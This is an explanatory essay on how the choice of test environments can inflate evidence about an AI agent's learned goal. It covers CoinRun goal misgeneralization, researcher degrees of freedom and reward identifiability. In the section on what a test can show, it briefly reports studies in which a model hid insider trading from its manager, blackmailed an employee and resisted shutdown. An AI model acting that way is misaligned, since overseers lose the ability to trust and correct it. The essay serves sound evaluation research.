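# How the choice of test environments can inflate evidence about an AI agent's goal

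## Inferring an agent's goal from changed test environments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze or a video game, receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want, and adjusts itself to earn more. An agent that scores well in training may still have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended, because pursuing either goal can earn the same reward in the training environments.

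Researchers usually infer which goal an agent has learned by changing its environment and observing its behavior. They move the object that gave the reward, add a second object, lengthen the game or, with a language model, rewrite the scenario. The inference depends heavily on which changes they choose to try and report. If someone built ten altered mazes and published only the three in which the agent behaved as predicted, readers would take the results for much stronger evidence than they are, even if no one meant to mislead them.

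### The standard inference

Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. A level is one specific layout, such as a maze with its walls and goal object in fixed places. Because software generates levels by the thousand, researchers describe what an agent trained on as a training distribution, meaning the range of levels the generator can produce and how often each kind comes up. The test distribution is the range of levels they use to test the agent after training. A variant is a type of change, such as "coin placed at random", and can cover any number of levels.

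*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, so two goals can be compared in the same maze. In its example, a mouse searches for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese". "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy is best for the proxy goal but not for the intended one. A distinguishing variant consists of such levels.

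Problems arise when levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal are rare in training and common later. Training never finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed for a margin of error. They proved that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than that margin, some policy is good enough in training but afterwards pursues the proxy goal perfectly, at the expense of the intended one. They proved only that such a policy exists, so finding out which goal a particular network has learned still requires experiments.

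The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with automatically generated levels. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "move right" called for the same behavior. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned "move right".

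Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Competence matters because an agent that gets stuck or falls into pits gives little evidence about what it was heading for. "Goal" here describes behavior. In the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, the agent "appears to optimize" some other reward, whether or not the network represents that goal internally.

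Researchers have applied the same reasoning beyond platform games. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that did so. When the researchers swapped in an expert that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected negative reward. They also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, in which it first had to ask for the missing values. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?"

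In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used this method on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each object first, over 100 episodes per pair. Pairing 24 objects gave 276 test environments. They defined an agent's preferences as these frequencies. The preferences were fairly orderly, in that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Testing every pair gives researchers less room to pick which environments to use than testing a few, though Brown and Young still had to choose the colors and shapes.

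### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists had already met the problem of choice in a different form. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called it researcher degrees of freedom, meaning the decisions about design, analysis and reporting that a researcher can make after seeing some of the results. They demonstrated it with an experiment on 20 students, in which those who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who listened to an instrumental piece. A song can't change a person's date of birth, so the finding was necessarily false, even though the data were real and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test.

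Simmons and colleagues then published what they had left out. They had played three songs to 34 students and checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked the students ten other questions, including how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. The effect was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the age of each student's father.

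They also simulated how much such choices increase false positives. A conventional test has a 5% chance of reporting an effect where none exists. In 15,000 simulated samples with no real effect, each of four common choices raised that rate, and all four together raised it to 60.7%. The table lists their figures beside the nearest equivalent choices in a test like CoinRun.

| Liberty in a psychology study | False-positive rate | Equivalent with a test environment |
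|---|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes and report either one, or their average | 9.5% | Score reaching the coin, reaching the right-hand end, or the direction of the first moves |
| Add ten participants per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% | Run more levels, or train another agent, until the pattern appears |
| Adjust for gender, or leave it out | 11.7% | Count the levels where the agent got stuck, or leave them out |
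| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | Build several variants and report some of them |

The percentages from the simulated psychology studies do not apply to mazes, but liberties that each look harmless add up quickly there too.

The same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis and reports it, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They imagined a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. A difference only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would a difference only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees the pattern among men and runs a single sensible test on them, but would have run a different, equally sensible test if the data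 had been different. The 5% error rate depends on what the researcher would have done with every data set that might have turned up, so it no longer holds for a test chosen in light of the data. Gelman and Loken came to regret the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom", because people who know they did not search through many tests for a result hear it as an accusation and conclude that the problem does not affect them.

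### When the researcher builds the environment

Someone who tests an agent designs the whole situation, including the walls, objects, distances and rules of the game, and can redesign it after watching the agent play. A psychologist chooses the questions and the analysis but has to work with whoever takes part.

In a comment under the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, described how the team adjusted its test environments. In one example, the team wanted an agent to keep collecting shields, which protect against monsters, long after it should have switched to collecting apples. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the team made them faster. At another point it wandered without planning its path, and Shah recalled that the team had probably made the objects sparser or enlarged the grid. They "had to play around with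 the setup quite a bit" before they got clean results. Other ideas never reached the paper. In one, a language model that summarized news was supposed to invent facts when summarizing essays that had none. It sometimes did, but its behavior generally seemed odd rather than like the competent pursuit of a goal. Two of the team's examples came from systems built for other purposes and needed no such adjustments.

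These practices are ordinary engineering, not misconduct, and they suit the purpose of showing that goal misgeneralization exists. They cause problems when the environment is supposed to reveal which goal an agent has. Gelman and Loken's point then applies almost unchanged. If an agent does something unexpected in a new variant, the researcher might inspect the levels, find that an obstacle partly hides the coin, and fix them. If the agent had behaved as expected, the researcher wouldn't have looked for obstacles. The published study contains one variant and one analysis, both well justified, but the agent's behavior still influenced how the test was designed.

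When experiments are cheap to rerun, researchers can more easily try many test environments and report only those that support their claim about an agent's goal. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares three kinds of research. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each additional run takes more money and time. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test set and score are fixed. Behavioral experiments on AI agents are both cheap and open-ended, and readers of the published paper can't see which versions were tried and abandoned. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number, under 2,430 combinations of model, wording, question and analysis. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models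 from different companies that all showed the effect and presented this as a robustness check.

Testing an agent on more levels of one variant does not correct for how the researcher chose that variant. It is fair to object that Gelman and Loken themselves say multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement is precise. Experiments on agents often meet these conditions, and a researcher can run ten thousand levels overnight. But when those levels all come from the chosen variant, they measure almost exactly how often the agent runs past the coin in that variant and give no information about the variants that the researcher tried and dropped.

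### What a test can be evidence for

The choice of environment matters more for some claims about an agent than for others. People often confuse three claims: that an agent can behave in a certain way, that it does so at a certain rate, and that a particular goal explains the behavior.

One clear case is enough to show that a behavior can occur, however long anyone searched for it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, cites a study in which a language model traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The study's researchers rightly called this single scenario an "existence proof" and declined to say how likely the behavior was in practice.

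To estimate how often an agent behaves a certain way, researchers need to define a range of situations and sample from it. A rate measured in a scenario crafted to bring the behavior out applies only to that scenario. Summerfield and colleagues raise this problem with a well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee. They argue that the text closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how common such behavior would be elsewhere.

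Explaining a behavior is harder than showing that it occurs often, because even a real and frequent behavior can be explained wrongly. The chimpanzee in the title of *Lessons from a Chimp* is Nim, whom the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language in the 1970s. Nim made many signs, but when Terrace reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing it. He also saw that Nim might have been signing quickly and more or less at random until food arrived, rather than using grammar.

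Language models raise the same difficulty. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that resists shutdown in an experiment designed to produce resistance. The model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or a carefully built scenario may be able to push it into almost any behavior, not just resisting shutdown. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a single scenario, however often they run it. The paper proposes varying the threat to the model while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed, and checking whether the model's behavior changes with the threat.

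The choice of test environments can most inflate the claim that a goal explains an agent's behavior. Saying that the CoinRun agent's goal is "move right" implies a prediction about what it will do in levels that nobody has built yet, including levels with the coin behind the starting point or with no wall at the end. Each new variant could show the prediction to be wrong, so the explanation gains support each time the prediction holds. A reader who sees only the variants in which it held cannot tell how many others there were.

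## Why the same behavior fits several goals

Even a reader who sees every variant of the test environment may be unable to tell which goal an agent has, because two goals can lead to the same behavior in all of them. This problem is called underdetermination. Most of the theory about it comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher observes how a person or a trained network behaves and tries to infer the reward function behind that behavior.

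### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. Take a world with a finite number of states, such as the squares of a maze, in which the agent receives a reward for each state it enters. A reward one step further off counts γ times as much, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is then optimal exactly when, for every action a,

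(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, Pₐ holds the corresponding probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The inequality means that departing from the policy once, in any state, would not leave the agent better off.

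Infinitely many rewards make the observed behavior optimal. R = 0 always does, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the rewards using rules of thumb, including a preference for rewards that are zero in most states. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they noted that other rules might also be useful.

Preferring the simplest explanation can mislead. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The simplest explanation is that only x is rewarding, but the behavior also fits a second explanation, that another square, y, might carry a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. In further mazes from the example, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away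 and y is at most four, which shows that it does value y.

### What other environments can settle

Amin and Singh distinguished two reasons why an agent's reward can remain unknown. Representational unidentifiability arises when rewards differ only in their scale and zero point. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, so the two can be treated as the same. They also included the all-zero reward in this category because it fits any behavior. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in those the researcher has observed. For example, someone who has watched an agent only on the CoinRun training levels cannot tell whether its goal is "get the coin" or "move right".

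An experimenter with enough control can remove experimental unidentifiability completely. Amin and Singh's procedure begins by pairing off the states and letting the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to the other. One environment can hold all these choices. The preferred states advance through a knockout tournament until one is left, and a similar tournament finds the worst state. In every remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows how much it values each state relative to those two. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, ten rounds for each tournament and seven adjustments of the odds would be enough.

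This experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, which is impossible when building a maze. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. They measured the error in the worst-estimated square. With a single maze, the best method they tried was off by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the error was about 0.97 when the mazes were drawn at random and 0.27 when a program chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. A researcher who chooses environments to eliminate rival goals therefore learns more than one who chooses them at random, so the freedom to choose is not a defect in itself.

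An observer who can't choose the tasks has no guarantee of identifying the agent's reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a setting in which someone else chooses them. If the same task keeps being chosen, the observer learns nothing about the reward beyond what the first task revealed.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reached a similar result for agents that act partly at random. Their agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it takes better actions more often but has some chance of taking any action. Observing how often it takes each action reveals more than observing a single best action, but not enough to identify the reward function. With 100 squares and four moves, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy has only 300 independent numbers, because the four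 probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so 100 of the reward function's numbers can take any values. If the researcher also observes the agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different γ, the reward is determined up to an added constant.

A researcher can check whether two environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the answer depends on the rank of a matrix built from both environments' transition probabilities and discount factors. They also found that no number of environments is enough when the world contains a variable, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the agent or anything else does. A reward for sunshine has no effect on the behavior of an agent that cannot influence the weather.

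All these results assume that the agent is optimal, or random in a known way, and that it has one fixed reward in every environment. They also assume that the states stay the same and only the connections between them change. Moving a wall in a grid maze fits that description if each state is a square. Moving the coin in CoinRun fits less well, because the agent sees the whole screen, and a screen with the coin in a new place is a new state. The mathematics doesn't connect the agent's reward in that state to its rewards in training, so a researcher has to add the connection, for instance by assuming that the reward depends only on a few features, such as touching the coin or moving to the right. Rolland and colleagues showed that such restrictions make a reward easier to identify, especially when there are fewer features, but the reward a researcher identifies this way depends partly on which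 features they chose.

### Goals and mistakes

Many more goals fit the same behavior if we don't assume that the agent is optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy, with any biases and mistakes. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. They were concerned with human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent. Testing in more environments does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows the complete policy.

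Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which goal an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and found that absurd explanations do very well. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another rewards the agent for doing whatever it does. Simplicity also barely distinguishes an explanation from its opposite. An agent that skillfully collects coins might instead hate coins and choose the worst action by its own standards at every step, and describing it this way takes hardly any more code.

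In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin might have the goal of moving right, or it might have the goal of getting the coin but fail to recognize one that isn't next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues describe the failure partly in these terms, writing that an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". The agent's skill at dodging obstacles shows that it can still navigate, but not that it can still recognize the coin.

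Researchers can reasonably rule out the more implausible planners by assumption, as people do whenever they guess what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a few modest ones might be enough. Their theorem covers only behavior, so it leaves open what researchers could learn from the training process or the inside of the network. But any claim about an agent's goal based on behavior alone depends on an assumption about which mistakes the agent makes.

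### Three goals in CoinRun

Even if the agent is competent, sees everything and has one fixed goal, the choice of variants determines which goals a test can distinguish. The table shows where an agent would go under each of three candidate goals. "The wall" is the tall wall beside the coin in training.

| Level | Goal: reach the coin | Goal: move right | Goal: reach the wall | Separates | Leaves tied |
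|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin beside the wall at the right-hand end | Right end | Right end | Right end | Nothing | All three |
| Coin on a ledge halfway along | Ledge | Right end | Right end | Coin from right, coin from wall | Right and wall |
| Start in the middle, coin at the left end | Left end | Right end | Right end | Coin from right, coin from wall | Right and wall |
| Mirror image: start at the right, coin and wall at the left | Left end | Stays at the right | Left end | Coin from right, wall from right | Coin and wall |
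| Start in the middle, wall at the left end, coin at the right end | Right end | Right end | Left end | Coin from wall, right from wall | Coin and right |
| Start in the middle, coin on a ledge overhead, wall at the left end | Ledge | Right end | Left end | All three | Nothing |

A researcher who wants to know whether the agent is after the coin or just moving right will naturally build the level with the coin on a ledge, and perhaps the one with the coin at the left end as a check. If the agent runs to the right-hand end in both, "move right" and "reach the wall" both fit its behavior. Although the levels look like different tests, they separate the same pairs of goals, and neither separates "move right" from "reach the wall". Someone who began by giving each of the three goals a probability of one third would now give these two one half each, and a thousand more levels of either kind wouldn't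 change that. Someone who had considered only the coin and the right-hand direction would be almost certain of "move right" after the same observations.

Langosco and colleagues wrote that other goals, such as heading for "a tall, left-facing wall", might explain the behavior, but that a plausible proxy goal was enough for their purposes. The phrase "left-facing" shows how easily a list of goals can turn out to be incomplete. In the table's levels with the wall at the left end, the agent would approach the wall from the right and see its other face, so those levels don't fairly test a goal that involves left-facing walls. An agent can reach a wall's left face only by moving right, so separating that goal from the goal of moving right takes a level with ground beyond the wall. This is why Langosco and colleagues built a level with a wall the agent could walk through. Each goal added to the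 list must also be separated from every other, so the number of pairs to separate grows from three with three goals to 45 with ten.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed their definition of a distinguishing level for training rather than for interpreting behavior, so it treats the two goals differently. A level counts as distinguishing when an agent can lose some of the intended reward by pursuing the proxy goal. Suppose that the cheese lies in the only corridor leading to the corner, and that reaching the cheese does not end the level. A mouse heading for the corner picks up the cheese on the way, as quickly as any mouse could, so the reward cannot discourage this behavior and the level does not count as distinguishing. But an observer who saw the mouse stop at the cheese would learn that it was not heading for the corner.

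Behavior on a distinguishing level can also fit both goals. The full name for such a level includes the word "possibly" because the definition requires only some of the policies that are best for the proxy goal to do badly on the intended one. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the corner and one passes the cheese, a mouse heading for the corner may take that one. The number of distinguishing levels in a test therefore does not show how many of them produced behavior that favored one goal over the other.

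In training, the remedy for underdetermination is to include enough distinguishing levels, meaning levels in which the goals call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many are needed in three simple maze games. With levels drawn at random, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough in the third. The researchers also tried training methods that favor levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner game, agents trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal even when only 1% of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing. The researchers proved that an ideal version would work however rare such levels were. Like Amin and Singh's maze-choosing program, these methods select environments that would expose a wrong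 goal.

### Goals that depend on context

Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese among 122 squares. Some agents did well when the cheese was in certain squares and poorly when it was in others. One might say that such an agent goes for the cheese in some situations and for the corner in others.

That may well be true, and nothing in the definition of a reward function forbids it. But adding conditions freely can make an explanation impossible to refute. An agent could follow any of the three goals in each of the table's five altered levels, which makes 243 possible sequences. Every sequence has a conditional goal that fits it perfectly, such as "the coin if it is on a ledge, the wall if the level is mirrored, otherwise the right-hand end". Since some conditional goal would have fitted whatever the agent did, the fit is no evidence for that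 goal. If the conditions merely list the levels already tested, the goal also gives no prediction for the next one. Such a goal is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the agent does.

Researchers may need such explanations for real agents, so they cannot simply ban them. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where they could specify some goals explicitly and not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues suggested that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, and tried to identify which features favored which goal.

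If they are right, asking for an agent's one goal is sometimes a mistake, and a set of variants that happens to share one of those features would make an agent with several goals seem to have only one. But almost any result can fit their suggestion until someone names the features. Testing it requires stating a condition first, for example that the mouse goes for cheese within five squares and otherwise for the corner, and then trying new mazes with cheese inside and outside that range. Brown and Young also made predictions that could have failed when they used a single score per object, with no conditions, to predict the held-out pairs. An account that adds conditions would have to predict new pairs better than those scores do, not just explain the misses afterwards.

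### Scoring goals against simple rules

An agent may have no goal and just follow a rule such as "turn right at a wall". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to compare goal-based and rule-based explanations by calculating how probable each makes the observed movements. The paper tests this method on a triangle moving through a grid that contains four colored balloons.

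Under the agent explanation, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but errs at some rate. Under the device explanation, it picks each move according to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and cell type, and four possible moves for each, which gives about 10¹⁴ rules even without randomness. Orseau and colleagues averaged over all goals and error rates for the agent explanation and over all rules for the device explanation. They gave the two explanations equal odds at the start and applied Bayes' rule.

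Langosco and colleagues built this comparison into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment while the agent explanation makes its movements more probable than the device explanation does. They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives results from both papers as negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. A difference of 2.3 means that the lower-scoring explanation makes the movements ten times as probable as the other does.

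| Behavior | Agent | Device | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 37.5 | 18.0 | Orseau and colleagues |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 | Orseau and colleagues |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 45.6 | 20.1 | Orseau and colleagues |
| Heads for one balloon, then another; one goal allowed | 92.1 | 64.5 | Orseau and colleagues |
| The same movements; changes of goal allowed | 30.3 | 64.5 | Orseau and colleagues |
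| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | Langosco and colleagues |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | Langosco and colleagues |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | Langosco and colleagues |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Langosco and colleagues |

Most of these verdicts match common sense, but they depend on which goals the researchers listed. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls" about the triangle that turns at walls, but that a simple rule explains its behavior better. However, their list of goals contained only the four balloons, so the calculation compared a rule about walls with an interest in balloons and did not include a goal of avoiding walls.

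For the triangle that changes direction, the better explanation depends on whether the model lets an agent change goals. If the agent can have only one goal, the device explanation makes the triangle's movements about a trillion times as probable as the agent explanation does. If the agent can change goals along the way, the agent explanation makes the same movements about 700 trillion times as probable as the device explanation does. The model penalizes this flexibility by giving a change of goal at step t a probability of only 1/(t + 1), so an explanation with many changes scores badly. A researcher who explains each new variant by adding a condition in words applies no such penalty.

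Langosco and colleagues did not allow changes of goal. They listed every accessible square, along with the real goal's current position, as possible goals with equal prior probability. They also wrote the movements themselves to imitate different kinds of success and failure, so the exercise shows that the definition gives the right answer when the goal is already known. The finding that the misgeneralizing policy is an agent is fairly robust to the prior. Making the old position a thousand times less probable in the prior would raise the score from 14.1 to at most about 21, still far below 30. Leaving out fixed-position goals would matter more, because the policy would then look like a very clumsy attempt to reach the real goal.

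Choosing between two goals is harder than choosing between an agent and a device. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two goals after a test equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the behavior is under one goal than under the other. In a level where only the coin has moved, "move right" and "reach the wall" make the behavior equally probable, so the multiplier is 1 and the answer depends entirely on the prior. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

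## What experimenters choose when they build a test level

If nobody can say in advance how plausible each goal is, the evidence has to come from levels where the goals call for different behavior. Building such a level takes many small decisions, and each can change which goal the agent seems to have. The CoinRun study is a good example because the researchers published it twice, first as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) and then in a revised version in 2022. Other teams later repeated the test with their own settings.

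### What to change and what to leave

To separate the coin from the right-hand end, the researchers moved the coin. The character still started on the left, and the tall wall still stood at the end. But a test level can also differ from the training levels in other ways. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the study (jbkjr is Jack Koch's username), reports a test of an agent that another team had trained and published. That agent also ran past the coin. Jacob Hilton, a member of that other team, replied that its agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test used a later edition that lacks some gray squares in the top left of the screen. Although the coin's position was therefore not the only change for this agent, Hilton still had "no doubt" that it was heading for the end of the level.

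Experimenters also choose where the coin can go. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the full paper on the DeepMind team's examples, Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun test. They picked a point along the length of the level and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. Coins placed this way lie where the character runs and lands, so an agent that ignores them will still touch many. If the coins hung high in the air, the same agent would miss more and seem more intent on moving right.

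Because the character could walk through the end wall, the test could distinguish the goal "move right" from the goal "reach the wall". An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the true rate of stopping in levels of this kind is unlikely to be above about 3%.

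The choice of what to measure also mattered. The network has two outputs: the policy, which picks the moves, and an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues compared this estimate across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, and then the character ran on. The estimate suggests that the proxy goal is the wall, while the moves suggest that it is moving right. The researchers reported both, but if they had measured only one, the goal they described would have depended on which one they chose.

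Another test made the agent choose between two objects in a maze. In the 2021 version, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. In the 2022 version, the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent took the gem in 89% of 102 levels. Both times the researchers concluded that the agent had generalized by color rather than shape, though a later re-examination of the test found a narrower explanation. The result can also depend on which color and shape the test compares. Brown and Young, who tested every pair of their 24 objects, found that shape usually mattered more than color. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest pull and black had the weakest. A test that compared the shape of a cross with the color black would therefore probably make shape look more important than a test with some other pair.

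### Keys and chests

In another of the study's mazes, the researchers changed quantities instead of positions. The agent collected keys, each of which could open one chest, and earned a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Koch and colleagues described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests".

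A reader of the forum post, adamShimi, suggested a slightly different description: the agent collects all the keys, then opens all the chests. Such an agent eventually does everything its designers wanted, and the delay reduces its reward only slightly. The researchers discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by about 5%. The agent's goal might also be to open chests, even though it acts as if keys were scarce, as they always were in training.

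The screen shows the collected keys in its top right corner, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the level trying to reach those pictures while chests stood unopened. This favors the researchers' description, because the behavior is hard to explain as a slow but sensible plan for opening chests. But it arose only because the display happens to show collected keys, and the researchers could have hidden them. A level with keys and no chests would be a cleaner test, because an agent that wants keys only to open chests would have no reason to collect them.

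*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes close to that design. A language model moved through a grid where it needed a key to open a door, and it reached the goal about 99% of the time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. They also built a grid with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. Useless keys systematically influenced the model's behavior. Picking up the key in the two-route grid adds no steps, so even a slight attraction to keys can affect which route the model takes. For the same reason, this grid cannot show that the model would give up any of its real goal for a key.

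### Which levels count, and as what

Experimenters also choose how to score the agent's behavior. Koch and colleagues sorted the CoinRun failures into two kinds. They counted a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective if it reached the end without the coin. The second kind supports the claim that the agent's goal is to "move right". An agent that runs into the coin by accident counts as successful, and because the coin ends the level, nobody can see where the agent would have gone next.

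Suppose an agent plays 100 levels. It dies in 20, runs into the coin in 45 and reaches the end without the coin in 35. It pursued the wrong goal in 35% of all levels, or in 44% of the levels it survived. If it touched the coin only by accident, one could also argue that it pursued the wrong goal in every level it survived.

Counting failures of objective separately from failures of capability matters for another of the team's results. Koch and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the training levels. As adamShimi pointed out, 2% was enough to cut failures of objective to about a third, but failures of capability became more common. An agent that dies early can't run past the coin, so some of the improvement may come from agents that died before showing which goal they had.

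In the test with the yellow gem and the red line, Langosco and colleagues excluded some levels and found that the agent took the gem in 89% of the rest, or about 91 of 102. If, for illustration, they had excluded 20 levels in which the agent reached neither object, it would have taken the gem in 75% of all levels. Excluding such levels makes sense for measuring which object the agent prefers, but not for measuring how reliably it pursues yellow things. Brown and Young recorded a separate outcome for episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, so readers can calculate the percentage with or without those episodes.

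An agent that scores low on the intended goal may just be lost rather than pursuing another goal, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the proxy goal. They diagnosed goal misgeneralization when agents did well in ordinary levels but, in distinguishing levels, scored low on the intended goal and high on the proxy. Some test levels were impossible to solve, so they took the scores of agents trained only on distinguishing levels, rather than a perfect score, as the best one could expect.

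### What an agent that ignored the coin would score

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent the same way Langosco and colleagues did and ran it through 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, they wrote a program that always moved right and chose at random whether to run, jump or drop down. It got the coin 55.50% of the time, so the agent's success rate on its own is weak evidence that it was after the coin.

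The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance over so many levels. But the agent had also learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it passed more of the places where a coin might be. Armstrong and colleagues thought this could plausibly explain the whole difference, and then watched the agent play. In one level they used as an illustration, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

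That is good evidence about this level, but it does not rule out a weak attraction to the coin that matters only when the coin is nearly on the agent's path. A better comparison would keep the agent's skills and remove only its view of the coin. Langosco and colleagues did this by testing their agents with an invisible coin. The agents missed a visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, which suggests that seeing the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an agent they had trained themselves, and it earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They had used a different training algorithm, a network with memory and their own rule for placing coins, and any of these could account for the different result.

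"Move right" still describes these agents much better than "get the coin". But the 2021 paper made the stronger claim that the agent generally ignores the coin "completely", and the invisible-coin comparison in the revised version is evidence against that.

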